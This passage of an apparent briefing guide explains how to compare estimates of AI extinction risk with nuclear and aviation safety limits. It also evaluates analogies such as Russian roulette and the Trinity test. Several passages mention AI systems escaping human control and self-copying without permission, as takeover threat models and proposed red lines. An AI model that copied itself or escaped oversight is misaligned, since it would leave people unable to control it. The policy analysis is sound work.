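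The actual accident rate may also differ from a regulator's goal. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although newer plants should do better than the average.

The units of a risk limit matter as much as the number. With about 440 reactors in operation, a probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year allows an average of one damaged core worldwide about every 23 years. Extinction can happen only once, so a limit on its probability has to cover all AI developers together. If ten developers each ran a separate risk of one in 100 million a year, the total would be about one in ten million a year.

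The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the average probability of a failure per flight-hour as the number of times engineers expect it over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of failure separately, not to crashes as a whole. For a model with a thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, that limit means 0.06 expected occurrences over the life of the fleet. This matches FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), which gives no number but defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

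Russell's stricter limit for AI is one in a billion per year, while the limit for an aircraft's controls is one in a billion per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the aircraft limit comes to about 1 in 114,000 per year for a system that runs all year, and Russell's limit is 8,760 times stricter. An official who hears "one in a billion" for both may think they require the same level of safety.

### Putting both numbers on the same period

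Nuclear limits apply to a year, while estimates of AI risk cover a decade, a century or no stated period. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *n* years converts to

annual probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

If humanity has a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, it has a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Assuming the risk is the same every year, its chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 0.9895, so the annual probability of extinction is about 1.05%. The same 10% spread over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

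Russell's ratio implies a time period that does not appear in the interview. Multiplying one in 100 million a year by 100,000 gives 1 in 1,000 a year, as does multiplying one in a billion by a million. At that rate, the cumulative risk takes about 105 years to reach 10%. The New World gets its factor of ten million by dividing a one-in-ten risk with no stated period by an annual limit, which is correct only if the whole risk falls in one year.

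The next table shows how many times larger each estimate is than each of four possible limits. The first column of ratios uses the American goal for core damage, and the second uses Russell's figure for a meltdown. The other two use Russell's range for extinction.

| Estimate | Per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% in 10 years | 2.8% | 280 times | 280,000 | 2.8 million | 28 million |
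| 10% in 10 years | 1.05% | 105 times | 105,000 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million |
| 10% in 74 years | 0.14% | 14 times | 14,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% in 78 years | 0.0049% | Half | 490 | 4,900 | 49,000 |

Changing the period from 10 years to 74 lowers the ratio by a factor of seven, while changing the limit can alter it by a factor of 100,000. The ratio also depends on the forecaster. The superforecasters' estimate is within the American goal for core damage but thousands of times higher than either of Russell's limits for extinction. The college graduates in the same tournament gave 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another. Their first answer puts the risk from AI at about 26,000 times the limit of one in 100 million, and their second puts it at less than a twentieth of that limit.

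The assumption of constant risk is doubtful for AI. If most of the danger comes in the few years when AI systems first overtake people, the risk in the worst year could be far above 1%. A briefer can avoid the assumption by converting the annual limit to a ten-year one. A limit of one in 100 million a year is equivalent to about one in 10 million over ten years. A 10% estimate for the decade is a million times that, however the risk is distributed among the years.

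Changing the period may also change how large a risk feels, though few experiments have tested this. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told people the chance of dying either on a single car trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, or over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Those who read the lifetime figures were more in favour of wearing seat belts. A 2006 study by Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated for 30 years than in one stated for a single year. Both studies used familiar, repeated risks, so they are weak evidence about how people perceive extinction risk. Still, "about 1% a year" could sound milder than "10% within ten years", so a briefer who needs the annual figure for a comparison should give the original beside it.

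### How much rarer should extinction be?

Regulators often require large accidents to be rarer than small ones. Koessler and colleagues describe a chart for this purpose, the *F/N diagram*, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents against the number of people they kill (N). A simple rule is to keep expected deaths constant, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare.

If a damaged reactor core killed 10,000 people, the American goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would allow one expected death a year per reactor. The figure of 10,000 deaths is pessimistic, since the accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the same rule would allow a probability of one in 8.2 billion a year. Russell's limits are 8 to 82 times more lenient. His argument starts with a meltdown limit that is too strict, but makes only a modest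 allowance for how much worse extinction is, so the two effects partly cancel out. Someone who also counts the loss of future generations would want an even lower limit.

A more modest comparison avoids this judgement by using the British limit on an individual's chance of dying. For extinction, that chance is the same as the probability of the event. A 10% estimate of extinction by AI within ten years gives every member of the public a 1.05% annual chance of being killed. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a risk from one plant unacceptable above 0.01% a year, so the estimate is about a hundred times the limit. The superforecasters' figure is about half the limit, but about 50 times the level that the regulator calls broadly acceptable.

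The result is less dramatic than Russell's "million times" but easier to defend. It uses a real standard with the right unit, and it counts extinction only as the listener's own death. A sceptical official can still reject the 10% estimate, but doesn't have to accept someone else's view of how bad extinction is to use the comparison.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators once had to withdraw their support for a comparison between nuclear accidents and other dangers. In October 1975, the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), by a team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team diagrammed how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. It then estimated the probability of each failure, multiplied the probabilities along each path to a meltdown and added the results, arriving at a meltdown probability of about 1 in 20,000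 per reactor-year.

The full study was long and technical, and many people knew it only through its executive summary. The summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from air crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes, hurricanes and meteorites. It estimated that a reactor accident among them would kill 1,000 people or more about once in a million years, the same frequency as for a meteorite. It put an individual's annual chance of death at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

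The NRC later appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the error ranges greatly understated. It called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" that did not make the uncertainties or the full consequences of an accident clear enough. The summary's charts of deaths, for example, covered people killed soon after an accident but not those who would die of cancer years later.

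In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March. By then US power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so if the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, the chance of a meltdown that early was below 5%. The accident made the meteorite comparison very hard to repeat, although one accident can't show that the estimate was wrong.

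The review criticized the summary for drawing similarly tidy lines for fires and air crashes, which have long records, and for large reactor accidents, which had never happened. Readers of the chart had little reason to trust one line less than another. The review did not conclude that reactors were more dangerous than meteorites. Russell's comparison also places an extremely uncertain number next to one that sounds exact, although it is meant to alarm people, whereas the summary reassured them.

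### Which comparisons people find acceptable

In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote the most influential advice on this subject, in a manual for chemical plant managers. Sandman later ran the experiments on a risk's position on a ladder. The manual sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how acceptable the public should find them. The AI examples below are not from the manual.

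| Rank | Kinds of comparison | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times; a risk and a standard; different estimates of the same risk | The specialists' 3% beside the superforecasters' 0.38% |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; alternative solutions; the same risk elsewhere | The risk with and without a pause |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all its sources | Extinction from AI beside extinction from any cause |
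| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; risks at work and in the environment; other risks from the same source; other causes of the same harm | Extinction from AI beside extinction from nuclear war |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Extinction from AI beside smoking or lightning |

Russell's argument compares AI risk with a standard set for a different technology, so it ranks closer to the bottom than comparisons with a standard usually do. A top-rank comparison would need a limit that someone had set for AI.

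The ranking came from its authors' judgement and experience, not from an experiment. In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it by asking four groups of people to rate the manual's 14 example statements about the risk from a chemical plant. They found no correlation between the groups' ratings and the manual's ranking. One possible reason was that participants read the statements calmly, whereas a plant manager may have to speak to angry neighbours. Branden Johnson repeated the test in 2003 and included a scenario with open conflict between the plant and the community, but the ranking matched people's ratings no better.

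A briefer therefore has no experimental evidence for choosing a comparison by its place in the ranking. The tests also measured how people rated a statement, not whether they could use the number correctly. A briefing about a pause still needs to compare acting with not acting, wherever that comparison ranks.

### Why equal probabilities are not equally acceptable

People judge a risk by more than its probability. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities with their benefits and concluded that the public accepts risks it chooses, such as skiing, at about 1,000 times the level of risks that others impose. If that factor held for AI, a limit based on voluntary risks such as driving or smoking would be far too lenient.

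Psychologists led by Fischhoff and Slovic questioned Starr's explanation. They asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on characteristics such as control, familiarity and the number of people an accident could kill at once. Many of the characteristics were correlated, and one group, which they called *dread*, included lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential and involuntary exposure. Nuclear power scored high on dread, and people wanted strict regulation of high-dread risks. People may therefore accept voluntary risks more readily, as Starr found, partly because imposed risks are often also the ones that can kill many people at once.

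Extinction from AI would have nearly every feature that makes a risk less acceptable. The people exposed have not agreed to the risk, and most have no control over it. Russell asked Whitworth who gives developers the right to run this risk without consulting everyone else. The people who expect to profit are a small fraction of those who would die.

Benefits can justify accepting more risk. Countries accept some risk from reactors in exchange for electricity, and a minister may reasonably accept more from AI if it is likely to cure diseases. Koessler and colleagues list how to weigh benefits against harms as one of three value judgements behind any limit, along with how much to count the cost of safety measures and how to treat uncertainty. But a benefit justifies a risk only if people can't get it more safely. Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not need human-level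 AI, citing specialised programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A limit for those programs could be very different from a limit for systems that might escape human control.

British regulators handle such trade-offs with a middle category between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. An operator in this category must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*, which in practice means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and say that it can stifle innovation. The middle category helps a briefer because not every estimate has to be labelled "safe" or "too dangerous". The superforecasters' estimate falls in this category, so an official can usefully ask which cheap precautions developers have not yet taken.

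### Engineering estimates and expert guesses

Russell acknowledges on The Diary Of A CEO that nuclear operators support their numbers with a huge mathematical analysis of components, backup systems and procedures, while the company heads' 25% is "just a seat of the pants guess" because developers do not understand how their systems work. Dividing a guess by an engineering limit gives an answer that looks precise but is as uncertain as the guess. The ratio would be a million if the true risk were 10%, but only a thousand if it were 0.01%.

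Saeri and colleagues give a similar caution about their Delphi study. They call 10% a descriptive reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", and note that small changes in the definitions of harm could move some risks above or below it.

Engineering risk estimates also rely partly on judgement, as the Lewis review showed, though less than AI estimates do. Nuclear engineers can count how often valves stick, but they have to use judgement about earthquakes, human error and failures that share a cause. Aviation regulators do not use numbers where they have no basis for them. The FAA intended its probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. For cabin safety equipment, such as evacuation slides, too many factors affect an emergency to calculate a probability, so the agency accepts particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also requires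 that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable.

A regulator would refuse a licence to a reactor operator who could only guess at the chance of a meltdown, whether the guess was "maybe 10%" or "probably tiny", because the operator had not shown that the plant was safe. This reasoning supports Russell's policy better than the ratio does. According to The New World, Russell wants developers to prove that the risk of losing control is below a set limit before they release a product. On this view, the company heads' guesses matter mainly because they show that no such proof exists. The policy's weakness is that developers may be unable to prove this for any general-purpose AI, even a harmless one. Russell says companies already object that they don't know how.

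Regulatory comparisons can be useful even before the estimates improve, because an uncertain estimate can still be clearly above or below a limit. If someone believes that the risk is at least 1% within ten years, that implies an annual risk of at least about 0.1%, which is ten times the British limit for an individual. No plausible correction to the arithmetic would bring it under that limit. For someone closer to the superforecasters' view, the briefer should explain that the answer depends on which limit is used.

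### Proposed limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, and a *capability threshold* depends on what the model can do. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm directly, as nuclear standards do. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

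Risk thresholds are defined in terms of harm, which society cares about, rather than computing power. They let a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and they make it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But they depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, and they give companies an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using them mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, and basing final decisions on capabilities.

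AI companies have mostly not set measurable limits on the risk they will accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises thresholds that use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, because no regulator could enforce them consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. The developer defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

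*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers also rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. This conflicts with an absolute limit like the one Russell proposes. If five companies release similar models, each can say that its own adds little to the risk from the other four, even if the total risk is far above what a regulator would allow.

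Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put numbers on the problem. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success,

and subtract the result without AI from the result with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, and AI is responsible for the extra $125 million. A regulator could then cap that amount for every company.

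The method works best for cybercrime, although the researchers still had to assume many of the inputs. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. They also point to laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The laws specify an amount of harm but no maximum probability, and that amount is far below the million deaths of an AI catastrophe. A limit for extinction would have to be based on even thinner evidence than exists for biological weapons.

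Governments can also forbid particular behaviour without specifying probabilities, much as the FAA requires design features. In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell proposed red lines that would forbid AI systems from ever copying themselves without permission, posing as humans or advising terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector can look for violations without estimating p(doom), although compliance would not prove that the risk of extinction was below one in 100 million.

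The UK government uses one numerical cut-off that affects AI, but it does so to decide which risks to plan for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year or a horizon beyond two years. Even the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is above the likelihood cut-off, but the assessment would leave out a danger that will arise only in three years, however probable it is.

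Mengesha and colleagues warn that arguments about where a threshold lies, or whether a technology has crossed it, can stall action. They suggest listing the abilities a government would need in many different AI crises, then starting with those that help in most of them. In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, so the order may change. If it holds, officials could start building those two abilities while they still disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 0.38%.

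## Using the aircraft, Russian roulette and atomic-test analogies

An analogy puts listeners in a situation where the right choice usually seems obvious, whereas a regulator's limit gives them a second number to compare with an estimate of AI risk. Almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, so someone who accepts that comparison has more or less agreed that AI development should stop. A briefer therefore has to check more than the analogy's probability, because listeners also pick up ideas about who is at risk, whether those people agreed to it and what would be lost by refusing. Some of these ideas may not be true of AI.

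| | Aircraft | Russian roulette | Trinity test, 1945 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 10% | 1 in 6 | Below 3 in a million, by one account | Disputed, from below 0.1% to above 99% |
| **Who bears the risk** | Everyone aboard | The player | Everyone on Earth | Everyone on Earth |
| **Who consents** | Each passenger | The player | A few scientists and officials | Developers, and governments that allow them to continue |
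| **When the outcome comes** | Within hours | At once | Within seconds | Unknown, perhaps over years |
| **Cost of refusing** | Waiting for another flight | None | Delay to a wartime weapon | Rivals may continue anyway |
| **Benefit forgone** | The trip | None, or a bet | The bomb | Possible cures, wealth and discoveries |
| **Are the odds known?** | Yes, for ordinary flights | Yes | No, but physicists could calculate whether ignition was possible | No |

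### An aircraft that might crash

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, used the aircraft analogy in a New York Times essay in March 2023. They asked readers whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it put its chance of crashing at 10% or more. The figure came from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 10% when asked how likely it was that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A broader question, about AI causing the same outcomes in any way, had a median of only 5%, which would have halved the crash risk in the analogy.

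Parts of the aircraft analogy fit AI well. The passengers would all die together, they can't inspect the engines, and they depend on specialists who disagree. But people know what a normal flight is like, and with roughly 100,000 flights a day, a 10% crash rate would mean about 10,000 crashes daily. A passenger who refuses to board can expect a far safer aircraft later, whereas nobody knows whether delaying AI would make it much safer. A passenger can also avoid the risk by staying on the ground, while citizens of a country that stops developing AI are still exposed to what other countries build.

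In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses a similar analogy of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the driver and three passengers. Häggström points out that AI differs in three ways: there are no reliable odds, there is far more to gain and to lose, and developers have not asked most people's permission. In his view, each difference is a reason for AI developers to be more careful than the driver.

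The larger number of people at risk does not by itself make AI a worse bargain than the taxi, because AI could also benefit more people. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of death loses about five months on average (1% of 40 years). The taxi offers five minutes in return, but an AI system that cured common diseases might offer more than five months. To show that AI is the worse bargain, Häggström needs a further argument, such as the claim that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents future generations. He considers that argument but prefers not to rely on it.

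His point about permission is stronger, but the image of a passenger deciding whether to board doesn't help make it. If everyone had a veto, almost no large engineering project could go ahead. Häggström instead argues for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. A minister is more like the authority that certifies the aircraft than a passenger, and can order inspections or a delay as well as approve or refuse.

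### Russian roulette

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that he objected to governments letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The remark includes no probability, but a revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 1 in 6 chance of firing, or about 17%, and a listener may take that as Russell's estimate.

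The company heads' estimates of 10–25% are close to the 17% risk in Russian roulette, but many other forecasts are much lower. To match them, a briefer would need a gun with more chambers: ten for Hubinger's 10%, 33 for the tournament specialists' 3% and 333 for the expert panel's 0.3%. With 333 chambers, listeners may still picture a gun at someone's head and feel much the same about it.

In ordinary Russian roulette, the players risk their own lives. Russell's version has companies pointing the gun at everyone else while governments watch, which fits AI better. It also implies that the companies have no good reason to take the risk, since people play roulette only for a thrill or a bet. AI developers hope to produce medicines and other benefits, even if they are wrong to take the risk. Russell's own explanation of their motives is more sympathetic. According to Bove, he believes each company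 head wants to stop but can't do so alone, because competitors would take over and investors would remove anyone who tried. A briefer who uses the analogy should add this, because the remedy for a race is an agreement that binds all the competitors.

The game also raises the question of how many times developers will pull the trigger. If a player spins the cylinder before each turn, the chance of surviving four turns is

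(5/6)⁴ ≈ 48%.

AI companies release new models repeatedly, so a small risk from each release could add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development would not justify halting it, since AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against treating such a risk as an acceptable limit for each model separately. With a 2% risk per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. That calculation assumes that every release is equally dangerous and the risks are independent. In practice, developers may learn from earlier models, or later models may be much more dangerous because they are more capable.

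The roulette analogy could also distort which safety measures officials prefer. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which someone forced to play can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both cut the risk of death by about 17 percentage points. Few proposed AI safety measures would remove the risk completely. The Delphi experts' drop from 21.5% to 12% is like removing a little over half a bullet. An official using this analogy might undervalue that reduction because the gun would still be loaded.

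### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists worried that the heat would set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and that the reaction would spread around the world. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students proposed that AI companies make a comparable safety calculation of the probability of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

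PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* puts Compton's estimate of the danger at slightly less than one in three million. The original account is an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In it, Compton recalled deciding some 17 years earlier to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. That limit is about nine times the figure in PC Gamer.

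Physicists disagreed about whether the danger had a probability at all. Hans Bethe, who had examined Teller's idea in 1942, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that probability was not involved. In a technical report, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, which gave a margin of safety rather than odds. The report dates from 1946, so its closing call for further work is poor evidence of what the physicists believed in July 1945, though Häggström quotes it as a sign that doubts remained when the test went ahead.

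In the Trinity test, as with AI, a few people made a decision for everyone, without public consent and with no earlier case to learn from. But officials know that the test did not ignite the atmosphere, and could reasonably conclude that experts worried about the end of the world once before and were wrong. A briefer who wants to avoid this should explain that the physicists had equations for how hot air gains and loses energy, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape control.

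PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% risk of catastrophe, conditional on companies racing to build superintelligence. The overall risk also depends on how likely that condition is. If, hypothetically, such a race had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2035, the risk from this route would be 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Comparing 90% with Compton's three in a million makes AI look 300,000 times more dangerous than Trinity, but Compton's figure was for a test that was about to take place, while Tegmark's assumes that superintelligence is built. Tegmark's demand that companies publish a calculation doesn't depend on this comparison, and a minister could support it while thinking that 90% is far too high.

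### Do vivid outcomes weaken attention to probability?

*Probability neglect*, a term introduced by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that the tendency is strongest when people are thinking about the worst case or feeling intense emotion. Sunstein claims that large differences in probability affect them much less than they should, not that they ignore probability altogether. If he is right, an analogy that makes AI catastrophe more vivid could lead an official to respond to estimates of 0.3% and 30% in nearly the same way.

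Much of the evidence comes from asking people what they would pay to avoid something unpleasant. In one experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), people imagined a 1% or a 99% chance of either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others also read a gruesome description of the disease.

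| Outcome to avoid | Payment at the lower risk | Payment at the higher risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 loss (1% or 99%) | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock (1% or 99%) | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |
| Cancer, plain description (1 in a million or 1 in 100,000) | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Cancer, gruesome description (same risks) | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

The first two rows are medians and the last two are averages. In both experiments, the more emotional version made people's payments depend less on the probability. The gruesome description more than tripled the average payment at the lower risk but hardly changed it at the higher one. Even with the plain description, the average payment was only about four times as high when the risk was ten times as high. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that the word "cancer" may already be emotional enough to have an effect, and the same could be true of "extinction".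 In that case, an analogy might add little to the distortion the subject already causes.

These results are less secure than they look. Each cancer group had between 13 and 20 students. In another part of their research, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. 35% chose the kiss when the prize was certain, and 70% chose it when there was only a 1% chance of getting the prize. A replication with 7,218 people found a small difference in the opposite direction, as 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failure and records no other attempt. The replication did not test the electric-shock result, which is closer to AI catastrophe because it involves something people fear.

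Zeckhauser and Sunstein also cite the experiment with news stories about radiation in homes, where a tenfold difference in risk affected only the people who read about radon. They attribute this to outrage at the nuclear waste in the other story. But the radon risks were thousands of times higher, and the people who read about nuclear waste may have found it harder to tell their smaller numbers apart.

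In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) ran a more careful test with 82 students. Each student first said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then made 44 choices between two drugs, each with some chance of causing a side effect, and 44 matching choices between chances of losing the sums they had named. Someone who judged the side effects only by those sums would choose the same way in both sets, but on average students did so only 55% of the time.

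The researchers then looked for students who seemed to follow *minimax*, the rule of always avoiding the worse outcome, however unlikely it is. Among students who saw the side effects without their money values, minimax best described 31% when they chose between drugs and none when they chose between sums of money. Another 29% weighed probabilities when choosing between drugs, and the remaining 40% fitted neither description. Strong feelings may therefore make some people ignore the odds while others still use them, and an average across a group of officials would hide this difference.

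In most of these studies, people only imagined the outcomes, but participants in *Money does not stink* gambled with real losses and real unpleasant smells. The paper reports that they were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with matching amounts of money. This result makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a quirk of hypothetical questions, although a bad smell is a very mild harm.

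None of these experiments tested an analogy. They changed the outcome or its description, whereas an analogy also changes who is responsible and what the listener can do. For perceived likelihood, the closest evidence is on anecdotes, which the Making Numbers Meaningful review found make an outcome seem more likely. A story about one patient gives readers someone to picture, as the Russian roulette analogy does, but the patient's illness really happened.

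### Is it a mistake to care about more than probability?

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's wider account of public fear. They argue that people form views about risk that fit their values and their idea of a good society, which they call *cultural cognition*. They also argue that fears Sunstein regards as irrational may express those values, so leaving decisions to experts who weigh costs and benefits would exclude the public's values along with its errors. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition results from people's limited ability to reason about risk. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that experts' judgements also reflect their values, and that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's.

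This dispute affects how a briefer should interpret an official's reaction to the roulette analogy. An official who recommends the same strict law whether the risk is 1% or 10% may have been too frightened to notice the difference, or may believe that no company has the right to impose either risk without permission. In the second case, the analogy has drawn attention to a principle, and the briefer has no error to correct. The briefer can find out which explanation is right by asking how the recommendation would change if the public had agreed to the risk.

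Sunstein also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, in which concentrating on the worst case may be sensible. Someone who thinks every p(doom) estimate is meaningless could therefore defend a minimax approach to AI. But a briefer who presents 10% as a usable estimate can't also tell officials to ignore how large it is.

People consider probability more carefully when they can see what they would give up by taking precautions. Sunstein cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other travellers to reduce a small risk of an air disaster, presumably because they would have to make the sacrifice more often. In the usual aircraft and roulette analogies, people give up almost nothing by refusing to board or play. A briefer can correct this by naming the actual alternatives, such as a six-month pause that rivals may not join. This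 might help officials notice the difference between 1% and 10%.

### Evidence that analogies help people understand

Analogies can improve comprehension even if they distort feelings. In a 2013 study of medical risks, the psychologists Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that analogies could help people understand numerical health information, though how much depended on the difficulty of the problem and people's skill with numbers. These medical problems have correct answers, so researchers can check whether an analogy led people to the right one. For AI catastrophe, researchers could check whether officials remember the probability and its conditions, but not whether they have the right view of the risk.

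Climate change is closer to AI because it also involves an unprecedented future and political disagreement. In 2017, Kaitlin Raimi, Paul Stern and Alexander Maki reported two online experiments that compared climate change with medical decisions, disaster preparation and courtroom trials. None of the analogies improved people's knowledge of climate facts, but the medical one slightly helped people, especially conservatives, recognise some features of decisions about climate change, such as having to act before knowing exactly what the damage will be.

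The medical analogy may work better than Russian roulette because a patient with worrying symptoms can get tests, start a mild treatment or seek a second opinion, each with drawbacks, while a roulette player can only pull the trigger or refuse. An official using the medical analogy might therefore consider inspections or a limited delay. No one appears to have compared the two analogies for AI, and the medical one could mislead by suggesting that experts have seen the problem before.

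### Personal scenarios written with AI

A briefer could go further than an analogy and help each official imagine what a catastrophe would do to their own life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method in two experiments. Some participants gave a computer system details about themselves, and it wrote the opening of a story in which a policy risk had come true for them. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. Others read an expert's story on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

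The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding that left the scenario's writer waiting 14 months to see a specialist doctor. The second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people who wrote a personal scenario scored than each of the other groups.

| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
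| **How close the risk felt, compared with the expert's story** | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| **How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Support for policy, compared with the expert's story** | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| **Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing** | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The scenarios made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed support for policy much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. AI catastrophe was a little-known topic a few years ago, but many officials may have made up their minds after the publicity of autumn 2026, so the method may affect them less than it affected participants in the satellite experiment.

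The main outcome questions covered whether people could imagine the effects and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives, but not how likely they thought the event was. Someone can answer yes to both and still think the event will almost certainly never happen. The experiments also did not vary the probability of the cuts or the attack, so they can't show whether a personal scenario makes people more or less sensitive to probability.

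Some participants' complaints are relevant to AI. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others rejected the 14-month wait. An extinction scenario would need a series of specific events, and an official who found any one of them implausible might reject the whole estimate. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own troubles that they thought less about the policy. An official who spends seven minutes imagining a family's last day may likewise learn nothing about whether to fund model testing.

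### Could stronger feelings correct an error?

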